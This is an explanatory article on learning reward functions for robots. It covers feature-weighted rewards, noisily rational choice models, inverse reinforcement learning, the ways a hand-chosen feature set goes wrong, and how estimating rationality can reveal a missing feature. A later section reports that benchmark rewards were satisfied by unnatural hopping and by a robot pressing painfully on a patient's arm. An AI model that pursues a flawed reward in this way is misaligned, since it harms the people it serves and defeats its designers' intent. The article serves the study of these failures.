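# Why hand-designed reward features miss what users want, and how features can be learned

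## Rewards as weighted features

A reward function assigns a number to the behaviour of a robot or other AI system, with higher numbers for behaviour that somebody wants more. Planning and reinforcement learning algorithms can then search for the behaviour that scores highest. The hard part is obtaining the reward function. In a common design, an engineer picks a handful of *features*, which are measurable aspects of behaviour such as speed or distance to an obstacle, and the reward is a weighted sum of them. Reward learning fits the weights to what a person does or chooses, so nobody has to write them down. The features usually stay as the engineer defined them, so any feature the engineer left out stays missing throughout the learning that follows.

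Even people who perform a task well often cannot say how much weight they give each feature. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) uses the example of highway driving, where a driver trades off following distance, speed, distance from the curb and pedestrians, and perhaps a slight preference for the middle lane. Abbeel and Ng could drive competently but did not believe they could write down a reward for driving well. They reported that, in practice, engineers adjusted the reward by hand until the behaviour looked right.

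### The coffee task

Much recent work on robots uses the same household scene, in which a robot arm carries a cup of coffee across a table with a laptop on it. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) simulates this scene with a seven-jointed arm and a person nearby, and scores the arm's motions on four relevant features: horizontal distance to the laptop, height above the table, horizontal distance to the person, and how upright the cup stays.

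A *state* is a snapshot of everything the model tracks at one moment, here the arm's joint angles and the positions of the cup, the laptop and the person. A *trajectory*, written τ, is a sequence of states and actions, such as one complete motion from pick-up to delivery. A *policy* is the rule that selects an action in each state, so running a policy produces a trajectory. Each feature turns a state into a number, and adding those numbers along the trajectory gives a feature total, Φ₁(τ), Φ₂(τ) and so on. The *weight* on a feature gives its importance and its direction: a positive weight rewards more of the feature, a negative weight penalises it. The reward of the whole trajectory is then

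R(τ) = w·Φ(τ) = w₁Φ₁(τ) + w₂Φ₂(τ) + … + w_kΦ_k(τ).

This example uses invented numbers to show the arithmetic. Motion A carries the cup closely past the laptop, and Motion B swings wider and a little higher. Each motion has three waypoints. Distances are in metres, and uprightness is 1 for a level cup.

| Feature | Weight | Total for A | Total for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to laptop | 4 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
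| Height above table | −2 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Distance to person | 1 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| Uprightness of cup | 5 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

Motion A has a reward of 4.8 − 1.2 + 2.1 + 15 = 20.7, and motion B has a reward of 6.0 − 1.6 + 2.1 + 15 = 21.5. Somebody with these weights slightly prefers B, because the extra clearance from the laptop adds 1.2 and the extra height subtracts 0.4.

### Demonstrations, comparisons and corrections

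The robot has to infer the weights from human input, and three kinds are common in the literature. In a *demonstration*, the person performs the task, for instance by guiding the robot's arm by hand. In a *comparison*, the person sees two trajectories and picks one. In a *correction*, the person pushes or pulls the arm while it is moving.

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, showed that in all of these the person can be described as choosing an option from a set, and that choice is evidence about the reward. In a comparison, the set is explicit and has two options, while in a demonstration it is implicit and much larger because it contains every trajectory the person could have performed. One demonstration can therefore rule out more rewards than one comparison, but the inference depends on a guess about what else the person could have done. A correction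 needs another step because a push is not a trajectory. The learner smoothly bends the planned motion so that it passes through the position the person pushed the arm to, and treats the result as the person's choice.

*Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) treats a person's push on a robot as an observation about what the person wants. It describes the usual practice as treating contact as a disturbance, where the robot yields safely and then returns to its original behaviour once the person lets go.

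A correction is ambiguous, however. Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026), in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, pointed out that dragging an arm away from a laptop also moves it away from the table edge, lengthens its path and changes its posture, and any of these could be the reason for the drag. The invented numbers above show the same problem. A simple learning rule raises the weight of each feature whose total the correction increased and lowers the weight of each feature whose total it decreased. If the person pushes the arm from motion A to motion B, the laptop total rises by 0.3 and the height total by 0.2, so the rule raises both weights, even though this person wants the cup kept low. Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*, reduced this problem by updating only the weight of the feature that changed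 most.

Three research problems with similar names start from different evidence. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward from demonstrations of behaviour. Preference-based reward learning infers a reward from a person's choices between pairs of trajectories or, for a chatbot, pairs of responses. Inverse reward design (IRD) infers the true reward from the reward a designer wrote and the environment the designer wrote it for. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) posed this as a problem in its own right.

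### The noisily rational model

To learn from a choice, the robot needs a model of how choices depend on rewards. A model of a perfect chooser would fail at once, because people's hands slip and their attention wanders, and a single suboptimal demonstration would rule out the correct weights. Most of the work here assumes instead that people are *noisily rational*: they choose an option with probability proportional to the exponential of its reward,

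P(τ) ∝ exp(β w·Φ(τ)).

The *rationality coefficient* β sets how closely a person's choices follow the modelled reward. If β is 0, the person acts at random, and if β is infinite, they always optimise perfectly (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020, *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*). Psychologists and economists use the same model. Jeon and colleagues derived it by assuming that people settle for an option that is good enough on average, and otherwise assuming as little as possible.

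With two options the formula reduces to a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve, of the difference in reward:

P(B over A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β[R(B) − R(A)])).

For the two coffee motions the difference is 21.5 − 20.7 = 0.8. With β = 1 the model predicts that the person picks B with probability 1 / (1 + e^−0.8), or about 0.69. With β = 5 the probability is 0.98, and with β = 0 it is 0.5.

This calculation uses only the difference between the options, so a feature with the same value in both drops out. The cup is equally upright in A and B, so the person's answer gives no information about how much an upright cup matters. β and the weights also appear in the formula only as a product, so doubling every weight and halving β leaves all the probabilities unchanged. A learner that observes only choices therefore cannot separate the two without a convention, such as fixing β at 1.

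The learner then uses the same model to infer the weights from the person's choice. For each candidate set of weights, it computes how probable that choice would have been, and raises or lowers its belief in the candidate accordingly. Suppose it considers only two candidates, the weights in the table and a second set in which the laptop has zero weight. Under the second set, B is worse than A by 0.4, and the model gives a probability of about 0.40 that the person picks B. If the person does pick B, a learner that started at even odds now assigns a probability of about 63 per cent to the weights that include the laptop. Because one answer provides only limited evidence, methods of this kind rely on several.

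### Fitting weights by matching features

IRL usually works with averages over demonstrations. The *feature expectations* of a policy are the average feature totals it produces. Because the reward is linear, a policy's expected reward is the weights multiplied by its feature expectations, so two policies with equal feature expectations earn equal expected reward under any weights. Abbeel and Ng used this fact to build a learner that guesses some weights, computes the best policy for them, compares that policy's feature expectations with the expert's, and revises the guess. If the cup stays further from the laptop in the demonstrations than under the policy, the laptop weight tends to go up. Once the gap in feature expectations is no larger than some small ε, the learner's expected reward is within ε of the expert's, for any true weight vector of length at most 1. *Maximum Entropy Inverse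 Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) uses the same gap as the gradient, which is the direction in which to change the weights so that the noisily rational model (with β = 1) makes the demonstrations more probable.

Different sets of weights can explain the same behaviour. If every weight is zero, for example, all behaviour is equally good, so the demonstrations count as optimal. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) identified this degeneracy as a key issue and proposed preferring a reward that separates the observed policy from its rivals as widely as possible. Ziebart and colleagues chose the probability distribution over paths that matches the demonstrated features without otherwise favouring any path.

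These three papers also established the convention that the engineer supplies the features. For problems with too many states to give each its own reward, Ng and Russell approximated the reward as a weighted sum of feature functions, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains. Somebody has to choose those functions. Abbeel and Ng explicitly assumed that the features were known. In their driving example, a feature might record whether the car had just collided with another or whether it was in the middle lane.

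Ziebart and colleagues applied the convention to over 100,000 miles of GPS data from 25 taxi drivers around Pittsburgh. They described each route by 22 counts, which covered miles driven by type of road, speed and number of lanes, and the number of each kind of turn. The routes predicted with the fitted weights shared 78.8 per cent of their distance with the routes the drivers took, compared with 72.4 per cent when the prediction was always the fastest route. The researchers assumed that drivers were weighing time, safety, stress, fuel and maintenance, but none of the 22 counts distinguishes a road at rush hour from the same road at midnight. The fitted weights therefore cannot reproduce the preference of a driver who avoids a bridge only when it is congested.

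Later work kept this division of labour. Herman, Gindele and colleagues (2016) observed in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics* that once the features are given, estimating a reward means finding suitable weights. Arora, Doshi and Banerjee (2018) assumed throughout *A Framework and Method for Online Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the learner knows the features or selects them. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), the features could also come from a trained model or a language model, but the method still started with an existing set of candidates.

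### What a finite feature set rules out

The choice of features limits which rewards a system can learn. Suppose the engineer in the coffee task omits distance to the laptop. Motion C carries the cup over the keyboard, while motion D carries it beside the keyboard at the same height, at the same distance from the person, and just as level. The three remaining features have identical values for C and D, so any weights give the two motions the same reward, and the noisily rational model predicts that the person is equally likely to choose either, whatever the value of β. Even if the person picks D a hundred times in a row, the learner cannot represent the reason with these features.

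A more flexible formula would not break the tie between C and D. The engineer could replace the weighted sum with a large neural network, but it would still give them the same reward because their three input features are identical. The network could use those features in more complex ways. For example, height might matter only above a certain level or only when the cup is tilted. The 2022 paper by Bobu and colleagues states the general result that the space of possible reward functions has infinitely many dimensions, and a finite feature set keeps only some of them, however powerful the function that combines the features. Training the network on the raw state instead of features avoids this limit but takes far more human data.

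Engineers use only a few features because a small set leaves fewer possible rewards to tell apart, so learning needs less human input. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) gives this reason for limiting the features of robots that must learn from their users after deployment. A short list of weights is also easy to read. For example, Ziebart and colleagues could report what their model had learned about taxi drivers as a penalty in seconds for each kind of turn and for each mile of each type of road.

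## How a feature set goes wrong, and why designers get it wrong

Leaving out the laptop is one of several mistakes an engineer can make with the coffee robot's features. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* distinguishes three mistakes. The set can lack a relevant feature, include irrelevant ones, or describe a feature at the wrong level of abstraction. Other papers describe three more. The formula for a feature can be wrong, a feature can matter more in some contexts than in others, and two features can occur together in the engineer's workshop but not in somebody's home.

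### Six errors in the coffee task

A feature is *missing* when a person consistently prefers one of two motions that match on every feature in the set. If the set has no laptop feature, motion C, which passes over the keyboard, and motion D, which passes beside it, are such a pair. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) give an example from cars in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*. A reward that counts progress towards the destination but ignores the passenger's experience does not discourage hard acceleration and jerks.

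An *irrelevant* feature is one whose correct weight is zero, such as the distance to a bowl at the far end of the table. A feature set that includes one can still express the person's reward, so the only risk is that the learner gets the weight wrong. If the person's few demonstrations happen to pass far from the bowl, the learner may give that distance a positive weight, and the arm will make needless detours around the bowl.

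The *level of abstraction* is wrong when the engineer writes "distance to the laptop" and the person means "distance to electronics". On a table where the laptop is the only device, the two features have the same value. If there is also a phone beside the cup's path, they differ, and the robot carries coffee over the phone. The engineer can also make a feature too general. A feature for distance to any object would keep the cup away from the coaster it is supposed to land on.

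A feature with the wrong *functional form* measures the relevant quantity but uses the wrong formula. Suppose the laptop feature adds up the distance from the laptop at each waypoint. Motion E passes the laptop at 0.1, 0.7 and 0.7 metres, and motion F stays 0.5 metres away at all three waypoints. The distances total 1.5 for both motions, so they get the same reward, but a person who worries about spills within 30 centimetres would prefer F. A better feature would add up how far the cup intrudes into that 30-centimetre zone, which gives 0.2 for E and 0 for F. Unlike a missing feature, this error can be fixed with a more flexible function of the distance at each waypoint.

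Knox and colleagues found the same difficulty when they tried to define a self-driving taxi's progress as the fraction of the route covered. A taxi that always stops halfway averages 0.5, and so does one that completes half its trips and never starts the others, but the researchers would much rather use the second. They also pointed out that a weighted sum cannot express a conjunction such as "arrive without a collision". A reward for that conjunction should give 0 to a car that arrives after a collision and 0 to a car that stays safely parked. A weighted sum can do this only if the weights on "arrived" and "no collision" are both 0, and then a safe arrival also gets 0.

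The importance of a feature can also depend on context. *Context Matters* (Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu, 2025) uses the example of a mug near a laptop, where the distance matters when the mug is full and hardly matters when it is empty. A single fixed weight on distance will therefore be wrong for either the full mug or the empty one. Adding the mug's fullness as another term in the sum does not help, because the mug is equally full in both motions being compared and the term cancels out. The set needs a feature that combines the two quantities, such as fullness multiplied by closeness.

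Finally, two features can *coincide* in the design setting. Suppose the laptop in the engineer's kitchen always stands against the wall, so that distance to the laptop and distance to the wall are nearly equal. Data from that kitchen then determine only the sum of the two weights, so weights of 4 and 0, 0 and 4, or 2 and 2 all predict the same choices. In a home where the laptop stands in the middle of the table, these weights would produce different paths for the cup. Knox and colleagues describe a related problem of overlap. Penalties for collisions and for repair costs both count damage to the car, so a designer who sets their weights separately may penalize the same dent twice.

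### Telling a bad feature set from other faults

Poor behaviour may come from faulty features, wrong weights, careless answers from the person, or too few answers. Three checks distinguish these causes when the person's input consists of comparisons.

| Fault | Ask the same question again | Search for weights that fit the answers so far | Ask more varied questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing feature | Same answer | None fit | Still none fit |
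| Wrong weights | Same answer | Other weights fit | Those weights go on fitting |
| Careless answers | Answer sometimes changes | None fit exactly, and the misses are scattered | Misses stay scattered and average out |
| Too little data | Same answer | Many different weights fit | Fewer and fewer fit |

If the person picks B over A, the weights must satisfy w·[Φ(B) − Φ(A)] > 0. Each answer adds one such inequality, and linear programming can determine whether any weights satisfy them all. Without a laptop feature, motions C and D have the same feature values, so their inequality becomes 0 > 0, which no weights can satisfy. People make mistakes, so a few violated inequalities are weak evidence of a missing feature. If the violations have something in common, such as a laptop in every scene, a feature is probably missing.

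Repeating the question won't reveal a mistake that a person makes every time. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), two raters watched videos of simulated robots and judged whether each had completed its task. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.78 with the benchmark score on a set of robot-arm tasks, but 0.36 on tasks that involve physically assisting a patient. Success on the patient tasks depends on quantities such as contact force, which are hard to see in a video. A learner given such ratings could treat a consistent error in perception as a preference.

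An engineer can tell the feature errors apart by changing one thing at a time. If the person still wants clearance after a phone replaces the laptop, the feature is too narrow. If the preference fades when somebody empties the mug, the feature's importance depends on context. If the person distinguishes motions E and F, which have equal total distances, the formula is wrong. A preference between two motions that match on every measured quantity at every waypoint indicates a missing feature. When features coincide, many weights fit, just as they do when there is too little data. More questions from the same kitchen don't narrow the range, so the engineer has to move the laptop.

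### The argument from incomplete contracts

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) argue in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* that even careful designers will make errors like these, many of which look avoidable once someone has pointed them out. They take their argument from economists and legal scholars who study why contracts between people have gaps.

1. A reward function does for an AI agent what a contract does for a hired worker: it states what the agent receives for each action in each situation. A complete contract would cover every situation and bring the worker's incentives fully into line with the employer's aims.
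2. People routinely cannot write complete contracts. They do not foresee every situation, and working out and drafting more clauses takes effort. A clause is useless if it concerns something a court cannot observe or verify. Sometimes the parties leave a gap on purpose, expecting to renegotiate or to let a judge fill it when more information is available.
3. Reward designers face the same obstacles in another form. They also fail to foresee situations and have to ration their effort. In place of facts a court cannot verify, they meet quantities that no known technique can build into a reward. They too may release a reward that they plan to revise.
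4. Misspecified rewards are therefore "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable", and designers should plan for them.

The argument applies to missing features. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield observe that a designer thinks of "get coffee" as one task when it is several, including getting the coffee and not hurting anybody in the break room. Economists have studied what happens when an employer can measure only some of a worker's tasks. If a school pays teachers by test scores, they spend more time on test preparation and less on creative problem-solving, so a fixed salary may work better. Suppose the coffee robot's engineer can measure delivery time but has no feature for the risk of a spill. With a large weight on speed, the robot carries the cup straight over the laptop, so a smaller weight may be safer. The best weight for one feature can therefore depend on which others are missing.

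They also use an example from Amodei and colleagues (2016), in which a robot learns to carry boxes across an empty room and later finds a vase in its path. With no penalty for breaking the vase, the robot ignores it. A feature for vases would have had the same value on every path through the empty room, so testing there could not have revealed that it was missing.

The analogy is weak in several places, some of which Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield acknowledge. Part of the literature on contracts explains gaps as strategic, with one party keeping quiet about a contingency because raising it would give away valuable information. Machines do not bargain over their rewards, so this explanation applies poorly to them, but the other reasons for gaps are enough to support the conclusion. Another weakness is that workers have their own interests, whereas an AI system's goal is the one its designer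 supplied. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield reply that a conflict still arises whenever the written reward differs from what the designer wants. But that conflict results from the misspecified reward, so it cannot explain why the reward was misspecified.

People and robots differ most in how they handle gaps in their instructions. A human mover whose contract does not mention vases still walks around the vase, because courts, reputation and guilt add implied terms to the contract. A robot that maximises its written reward has no such terms, so a gap that is harmless in a contract can be serious in a reward. Language models have since made it easier to supply some of this background knowledge. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing*, for instance, uses one to widen "laptop" to "electronics".

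The argument gives reasons to expect gaps in any reward for an open-ended task, but it does not show how many there will be or how much harm they will do. A robot that makes coffee in one unchanging kitchen, for example, might need very few features. We need studies of designers at work to learn how often they go wrong, and in which way.

### Experiments on setting weights

Engineers still design most rewards by trial and error. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 expert reinforcement learning practitioners and found that 92 per cent had designed their most recent reward this way.

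The researchers then gave 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, most of them doctoral students, an hour to design a reward for a small grid world. Food lies in one corner and water in another. The agent becomes thirsty at random and can eat only when it is not thirsty. Its score is the number of steps, out of 200, on which it is not hungry. Participants chose a learning algorithm and its settings, and set four reward values, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. Of the 30 rewards, 25 made the right behaviour optimal when food and water lay in adjacent corners, but only 14 did when they lay in opposite corners.

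The failures occurred because most participants (83 per cent) rated how good each state was in isolation, whereas the agent maximises its total reward over time. One participant gave 1 point for being neither hungry nor thirsty and 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty. This ranks the states sensibly, but the agent earns the most reward by staying at the water and drinking indefinitely.

Booth and colleagues also found that people *overfit* rewards to a learning algorithm. They chose a reward that worked with one algorithm but did worse than an alternative with another. The researchers examined 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid at least in the easy layouts. Of these, 15 had earlier tried a reward that clearly beat their final choice under at least one of three standard algorithms. In one case, the discarded reward scored 138,092 over training and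 the submitted one scored 1,031. In a separate computer experiment, they ranked 5,196 rewards by how well an agent learned from them. Changing only the discount factor (how much later rewards count) from 0.99 to 0.8 produced an almost unrelated ranking, with a correlation of 0.07.

The choice of features did not cause these errors, because the four values cover every combination of hunger and thirst, and setting them to 0, 0, 1 and 1 reproduces the true score exactly. Trained people can therefore write a wrong reward even when the features are sufficient, so a bad reward alone is not evidence of a bad feature set.

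In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked 11 practitioners with master's degrees or doctorates to tune the reward weights for a harder task called Lunar Lander, a simulation in which a craft must touch down on a pad. The researchers fixed the eight features, which included change in distance to the pad, tilt, engine use, crashing and landing safely, and assumed that these were sufficient. Participants watched 15 pairs of video clips, saw which clip an expert preferred in each pair, and adjusted the weights until they were satisfied. All could see the total reward their weights gave each clip. Six also saw the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, a score from −1 to 1 for how well the reward's ranking of the clips agreed with the expert's.

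The researchers trained agents on each participant's final reward. On average, the agents landed on the pad 63 per cent of the time when the participant had seen the coefficient and 20 per cent when the participant had not. The groups were tiny, and in the group that had not seen it, one person's reward succeeded 99 per cent of the time while the other four never succeeded. Closer agreement with the expert also did not always mean more landings. A reward with a coefficient of 0.68 never produced a landing on the pad, and one with 0.62 always did.

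Participants' weights on distance ranged from −2,000 to +3, although a positive value rewards moving away from the pad, and their weights on a safe landing ranged from 5 to 10,000. One participant rewarded crashing. These ranges exaggerate the disagreement, because multiplying every weight by the same positive number leaves the best behaviour unchanged, so only the ratios matter. But the ratios also varied widely among the successful rewards. In the four that produced landings on the pad at least 99 per cent of the time, the safe-landing weight was between half and 100 times the size of the distance weight. A spread of weights therefore does not show that people wanted different things, since very different weights can produce equally good landings.

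### Evidence on the choice of features

Neither experiment let people choose the features. Evidence on that choice is more limited and comes mainly from reading published reward functions. Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 papers that applied reinforcement learning to autonomous driving, including all those they could find at leading robotics and machine-learning venues. They examined ten closely, usually by corresponding with the researchers who wrote them. For nine of the ten, they could estimate the total reward for a drive that crashes halfway and for a car that stays parked. In seven of those nine, the crash had the higher total.

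Poorly chosen weights explain part of this result. A reward by Chen, Yuan and Tomizuka (2019) subtracts 10 points for a collision and gives nearly 5 points for each tenth of a second of driving at 5 metres per second, so about a fifth of a second at that speed outweighs a crash. Four of the seven rewards, including this one, have a separate collision penalty that is too small. Two others, judging by their published formulas, apply a single penalty both to crashing and to failing to move. The parked car incurs that penalty too, so raising its weight doesn't change which outcome scores higher, and the designers needed a separate feature for each. The seventh reward, for a racing game, has no collision term.

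Knox and colleagues judged that 13 of the 19 papers rewarded not only the outcomes people want from a drive but also ways of driving, such as staying near the centre of the lane, steering straight and not changing lanes. These features usually coincide with good driving, but not in unusual situations. For example, a penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. The researchers acknowledge that judging whether a feature rewards a way of driving or an outcome is partly subjective.

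The feature sets were also short. Knox and colleagues list eight considerations that a driving reward may need to cover: progress, time, collisions, the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passenger's experience and effects on the outside world. Eight of the ten rewards they examined closely had only three to five terms, often with several devoted to speed and position, and none of the ten counted fuel. Some omissions may have been deliberate, since these were research systems, mostly in simulators. All eight research teams that described their design process started with a weighted sum, then adjusted the weights or revised the features until the car drove acceptably. This exposes a missing feature only if its absence causes visible trouble in the situations the team tests.

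Language models now write some reward functions as code and revise them after each round of training. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* compared six such methods and found that gains shrank in later rounds. Its explanation is that most of the generated rewards are weighted sums, and later rounds mainly tune the coefficients without changing the structure much. Automated design, like design by hand, may therefore tend to adjust weights when the features need changing.

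The same research found gaps in the hand-written rewards of widely used benchmarks. Hopping while facing backwards and rocking in place, both simple scripted behaviours, earned about as much as trained agents on the rewards for humanoid walking and crawling. Of 67 trained policies for those tasks, nine earned more than 75 per cent of the available reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. There were only two raters, both from the research team, but few people would accept that kind of hopping as walking. In another benchmark, a robot meant to scratch a patient's itch scored well on the main reward even though it at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain.

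## How a missing feature distorts the model of the user

Motions C and D were a special case because they differ only in whether the cup passes over the laptop, and the robot had no feature for that. Most pairs of options differ in several ways, so a learner that lacks the relevant feature attributes the user's choice to the features it does have and gives those features the wrong weights.

### Two routes past a laptop

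Suppose a robot can carry a cup along either of two routes. Route A is 4 units long and passes the laptop. Route B is 6 units long and avoids it. The user's true reward is −1 for each unit of length and −4 for passing the laptop, so A is worth −4 − 4 = −8 and B is worth −6. The difference is 2, so with β = 1 the noisily rational model predicts that the user picks B with probability σ(2) ≈ 0.88, where σ is the sigmoid function.

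Now suppose the engineer gave the robot only one feature, length, with weight w. Route B is 2 units longer than A, so the robot's model predicts that the user picks B with probability σ(2w). The user picks B 88 per cent of the time, and the model matches this only if w = +1. The robot therefore infers that the user likes long routes, although the true weight is −1. As long as the laptop stays where it is, this model predicts the user's choices between A and B as well as the correct one would.

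On a table without a laptop, A is worth −4 to the user and B is worth −6, so the user prefers A, but the robot takes B. The robot can also make mistakes with the laptop in place if it has more routes to choose from. For example, a route of length 12 that winds around the table and passes the laptop would be worth −16 to the user, but the robot scores it at +12, twice as high as B.

Going from A to B adds 2 units of length and removes one pass of the laptop, so each extra unit of length comes with half a pass fewer. The fitted weight on length is therefore the true weight, −1, plus the effect of half a pass fewer, (−4)(−½) = +2, which gives +1. Statisticians call this error omitted-variable bias. It grows with how much the user cares about the missing feature and how strongly that feature correlates with one the robot has.

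The fitted weight also depends on how often the laptop is on the table while the robot collects its data:

| Share of choices with a laptop on the table | How often the user picks B | Fitted weight on length |
|---|---|---|
| All | 88% | +1.0 |
| Three quarters | 69% | +0.4 |
| Half | 50% | 0 |
| One quarter | 31% | −0.4 |
| None | 12% | −1.0 |

The user has the same preferences in every row. When half of the choices involve a laptop, the fitted weight is 0 and the user seems to choose at random, even though they pick the better route 88 per cent of the time with or without the laptop.

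A missing feature can also weaken a weight without reversing it. Suppose the laptop is always on the table but stands beside route A half the time and beside route B the other half. The user picks B with probability 0.88 when the laptop is beside A, and with probability 0.002 when it is beside B, because B is then both longer and riskier. These average 0.44, which gives a fitted weight on length of about −0.12. The sign is right, but the size is only about an eighth of the true value. The laptop's position is no longer correlated with length, so its influence on the choices looks like noise.

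A model that lacks a feature can still fit consistent data perfectly by giving the wrong weight to a feature it has, which hides the omission. When the data are varied, the omission shows up only by making the user's choices look more random than they are.

### β as a measure of fit

Keeping track of uncertainty about the weights does not solve the problem of a missing feature, as *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) explains. A Bayesian learner compares its candidate rewards with one another but never checks whether any of them is correct. Suppose a learner considers only the weights +1 and −1, with β fixed at 1, and sees 100 choices, three quarters of them with a laptop on the table. The user picks B about 69 times. Each choice of B multiplies the odds in favour of +1 by 0.88/0.12, or about 7.4, and each choice of A divides them by the same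 amount. The learner ends up with odds of about 10³³ to 1 in favour of +1, even though both candidates fit badly, with +1 predicting 88 choices of B and −1 predicting 12.

Bobu and colleagues address this by estimating β as well as the weights. Most methods fix β in advance as an assumption about how careful people are, but they treat it as a measure of how well the robot's features can explain what the person did. When β is high for some set of weights, the person's input looks like a deliberate attempt to get more of the reward those weights define. If β is low for every set of weights, the input looks random under all of them, and the person may care about something the features cannot express.

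Separating β from the weights requires a convention. Bobu and colleagues, who extended the method in 2020, require the weight vector to have length 1, so β alone sets the scale. In the two-route example, the weight can then only be +1 or −1, and β is 1, 0.4, 0, 0.4 and 1 in the five rows of the table. The first row shows the method's weakness, because when all choices involve a laptop, the wrong weight gets a β of 1, the same β that the correct weight gets when none do.

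The 2020 version keeps a joint belief b(w, β) over weights and β, and updates it after each input:

b′(w, β) ∝ P(input | w, β) · b(w, β).

This update makes the robot learn less from input it cannot explain. When β is 0, the model gives every option the same probability whatever the weights are, so the input is no evidence for one set of weights over another. If the robot's belief concentrates near β = 0, its estimate of the weights changes little. Bobu and colleagues suggest that a robot working alongside somebody could stop and ask for clarification when β is below a threshold for all weights, while a robot working alone could ignore the correction and continue. They also suggest that a planner could average over the whole belief, so that poorly explained input has little effect on the motion it chooses.

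### Tests with demonstrations

It is difficult to compute how probable a demonstration is among all the motions the person could have made, so Bobu and colleagues approximated this set with 1,500 trajectories, each optimal for some randomly chosen weights. They considered 19 weight vectors and nine values of β from 0.01 to 100. For each of the 171 combinations, the program calculates how probable the demonstration is compared with the 1,500 alternatives and multiplies this by the previous belief in that combination. It then rescales the 171 results to add up to 1.

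The robot had three features: how efficient the motion was, how close the cup stayed to the table, and how far it came inside a fixed radius around a laptop. After a simulated perfect demonstration of keeping the cup low, the belief settled on the correct weights and the highest β. After a real person's less exact demonstration, it settled on the same weights but a moderately high β. The researchers then simulated a perfect demonstration of keeping the cup away from the person's body, for which the robot had no feature. The belief spread almost evenly over all the weights, at the lowest values of β. An imperfect demonstration of a known feature thus gave clearly different results from a perfect demonstration of an unknown one.

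The researchers next had 12 people guide a real seven-jointed robot arm as it carried a coffee cup over a laptop, from a high shelf to a table. They tested the method on four versions of this task.

In one version, the participants tried to protect the laptop, and the robot had a feature for this. Ten of the 12 demonstrations gave a high β to the correct weights. In the one the researchers show in detail, β peaked at 100, the top of the range. When they combined all 12, the belief still favoured the correct weights, but β peaked at about 1 because two participants had brought the cup too close to the laptop. Two careless demonstrations can therefore lower β a hundredfold even when the features are sufficient.

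In another version, the participants kept the cup away from their own bodies. No weights explained these demonstrations well, and the belief concentrated on the lowest values of β. Combining all 12 demonstrations strengthened this result.

The researchers repeated this body-avoiding task from a different starting position, where some paths that avoided the person also stayed far from the laptop. From one such demonstration, the robot inferred with high β that the person wanted to protect the laptop, which reproduces the first row of the table above with real people. Other participants took a short path around their bodies and ignored the laptop. The researchers analyse one of these paths in detail, and it gave a low β. When all 12 demonstrations were combined, the robot's belief still favoured protecting the laptop, but with a lower β than when participants really were protecting it.

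In the remaining version, the participants kept the cup close to the table. The robot's feature added up the distance to the table at every waypoint, so the best motion was to drop to the tabletop immediately and slide along it. Most people lowered the cup gradually, which looked careless under the robot's formula. A single demonstration therefore did not clearly identify the weights, but all 12 demonstrations together identified them with a reasonably high β. A feature with the wrong formula can thus cause some of the same problems as a missing feature.

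### Tests with corrections

A robot that responds to a push has to update its weights while moving, and estimating the weights and β jointly is too slow for that. Bobu and colleagues' 2018 paper splits the calculation into two steps. The robot first estimates β from how efficient the push was, then uses that estimate to set how much it learns from the push.

The first step assumes that people don't waste effort. If somebody wants the cup lower, they will push it more or less straight down. The robot works out how the push changed its features, then searches for the smallest push that would have changed them by the same amount. If u is the actual push and u* the smallest equivalent one, the estimate is

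β̂ = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²)),

where k is the number of dimensions in which the person can push and λ says how much people mind the effort.

Suppose an arm moves only vertically and sideways, height is the only feature, and λ = 1. Someone pushes the arm down with a force of 1 and sideways with a force of 3, so ‖u‖² = 1 + 9 = 10. A push straight down with a force of 1 would have changed the height just as much, so ‖u*‖² = 1 and β̂ = 2/(2 × 9) ≈ 0.11. This low value suggests that the person was mainly trying to do something other than change the height. If the sideways force had been only 0.2, ‖u‖² would have been 1.04 and β̂ would have been 25.

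In the second step, the robot converts β̂ into a probability that its features explain the push, by comparing it with values from earlier pushes whose purpose the researchers knew. The new rule multiplies the usual change in each weight by this probability, so the robot learns less from a push that its features are less likely to explain.

To collect the reference pushes, the researchers had 12 people each push the arm once during a motion to correct a particular feature, either the cup's height, its distance from the person, or its angle. The robot did not learn during these trials. Afterwards, the researchers calculated β̂ several times for each push, each time assuming that the robot had a different subset of the features. β̂ was significantly higher when the subset included the corrected feature (p = 0.0017), and close to 0 when it did not. Even when the subset included that feature,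 β̂ varied widely, so a single clumsy push can still be hard to classify. Pushes meant to correct a feature the robot lacked still noticeably changed the values of the features it had, so a robot that learned from every push would have changed weights that the person did not want to change.

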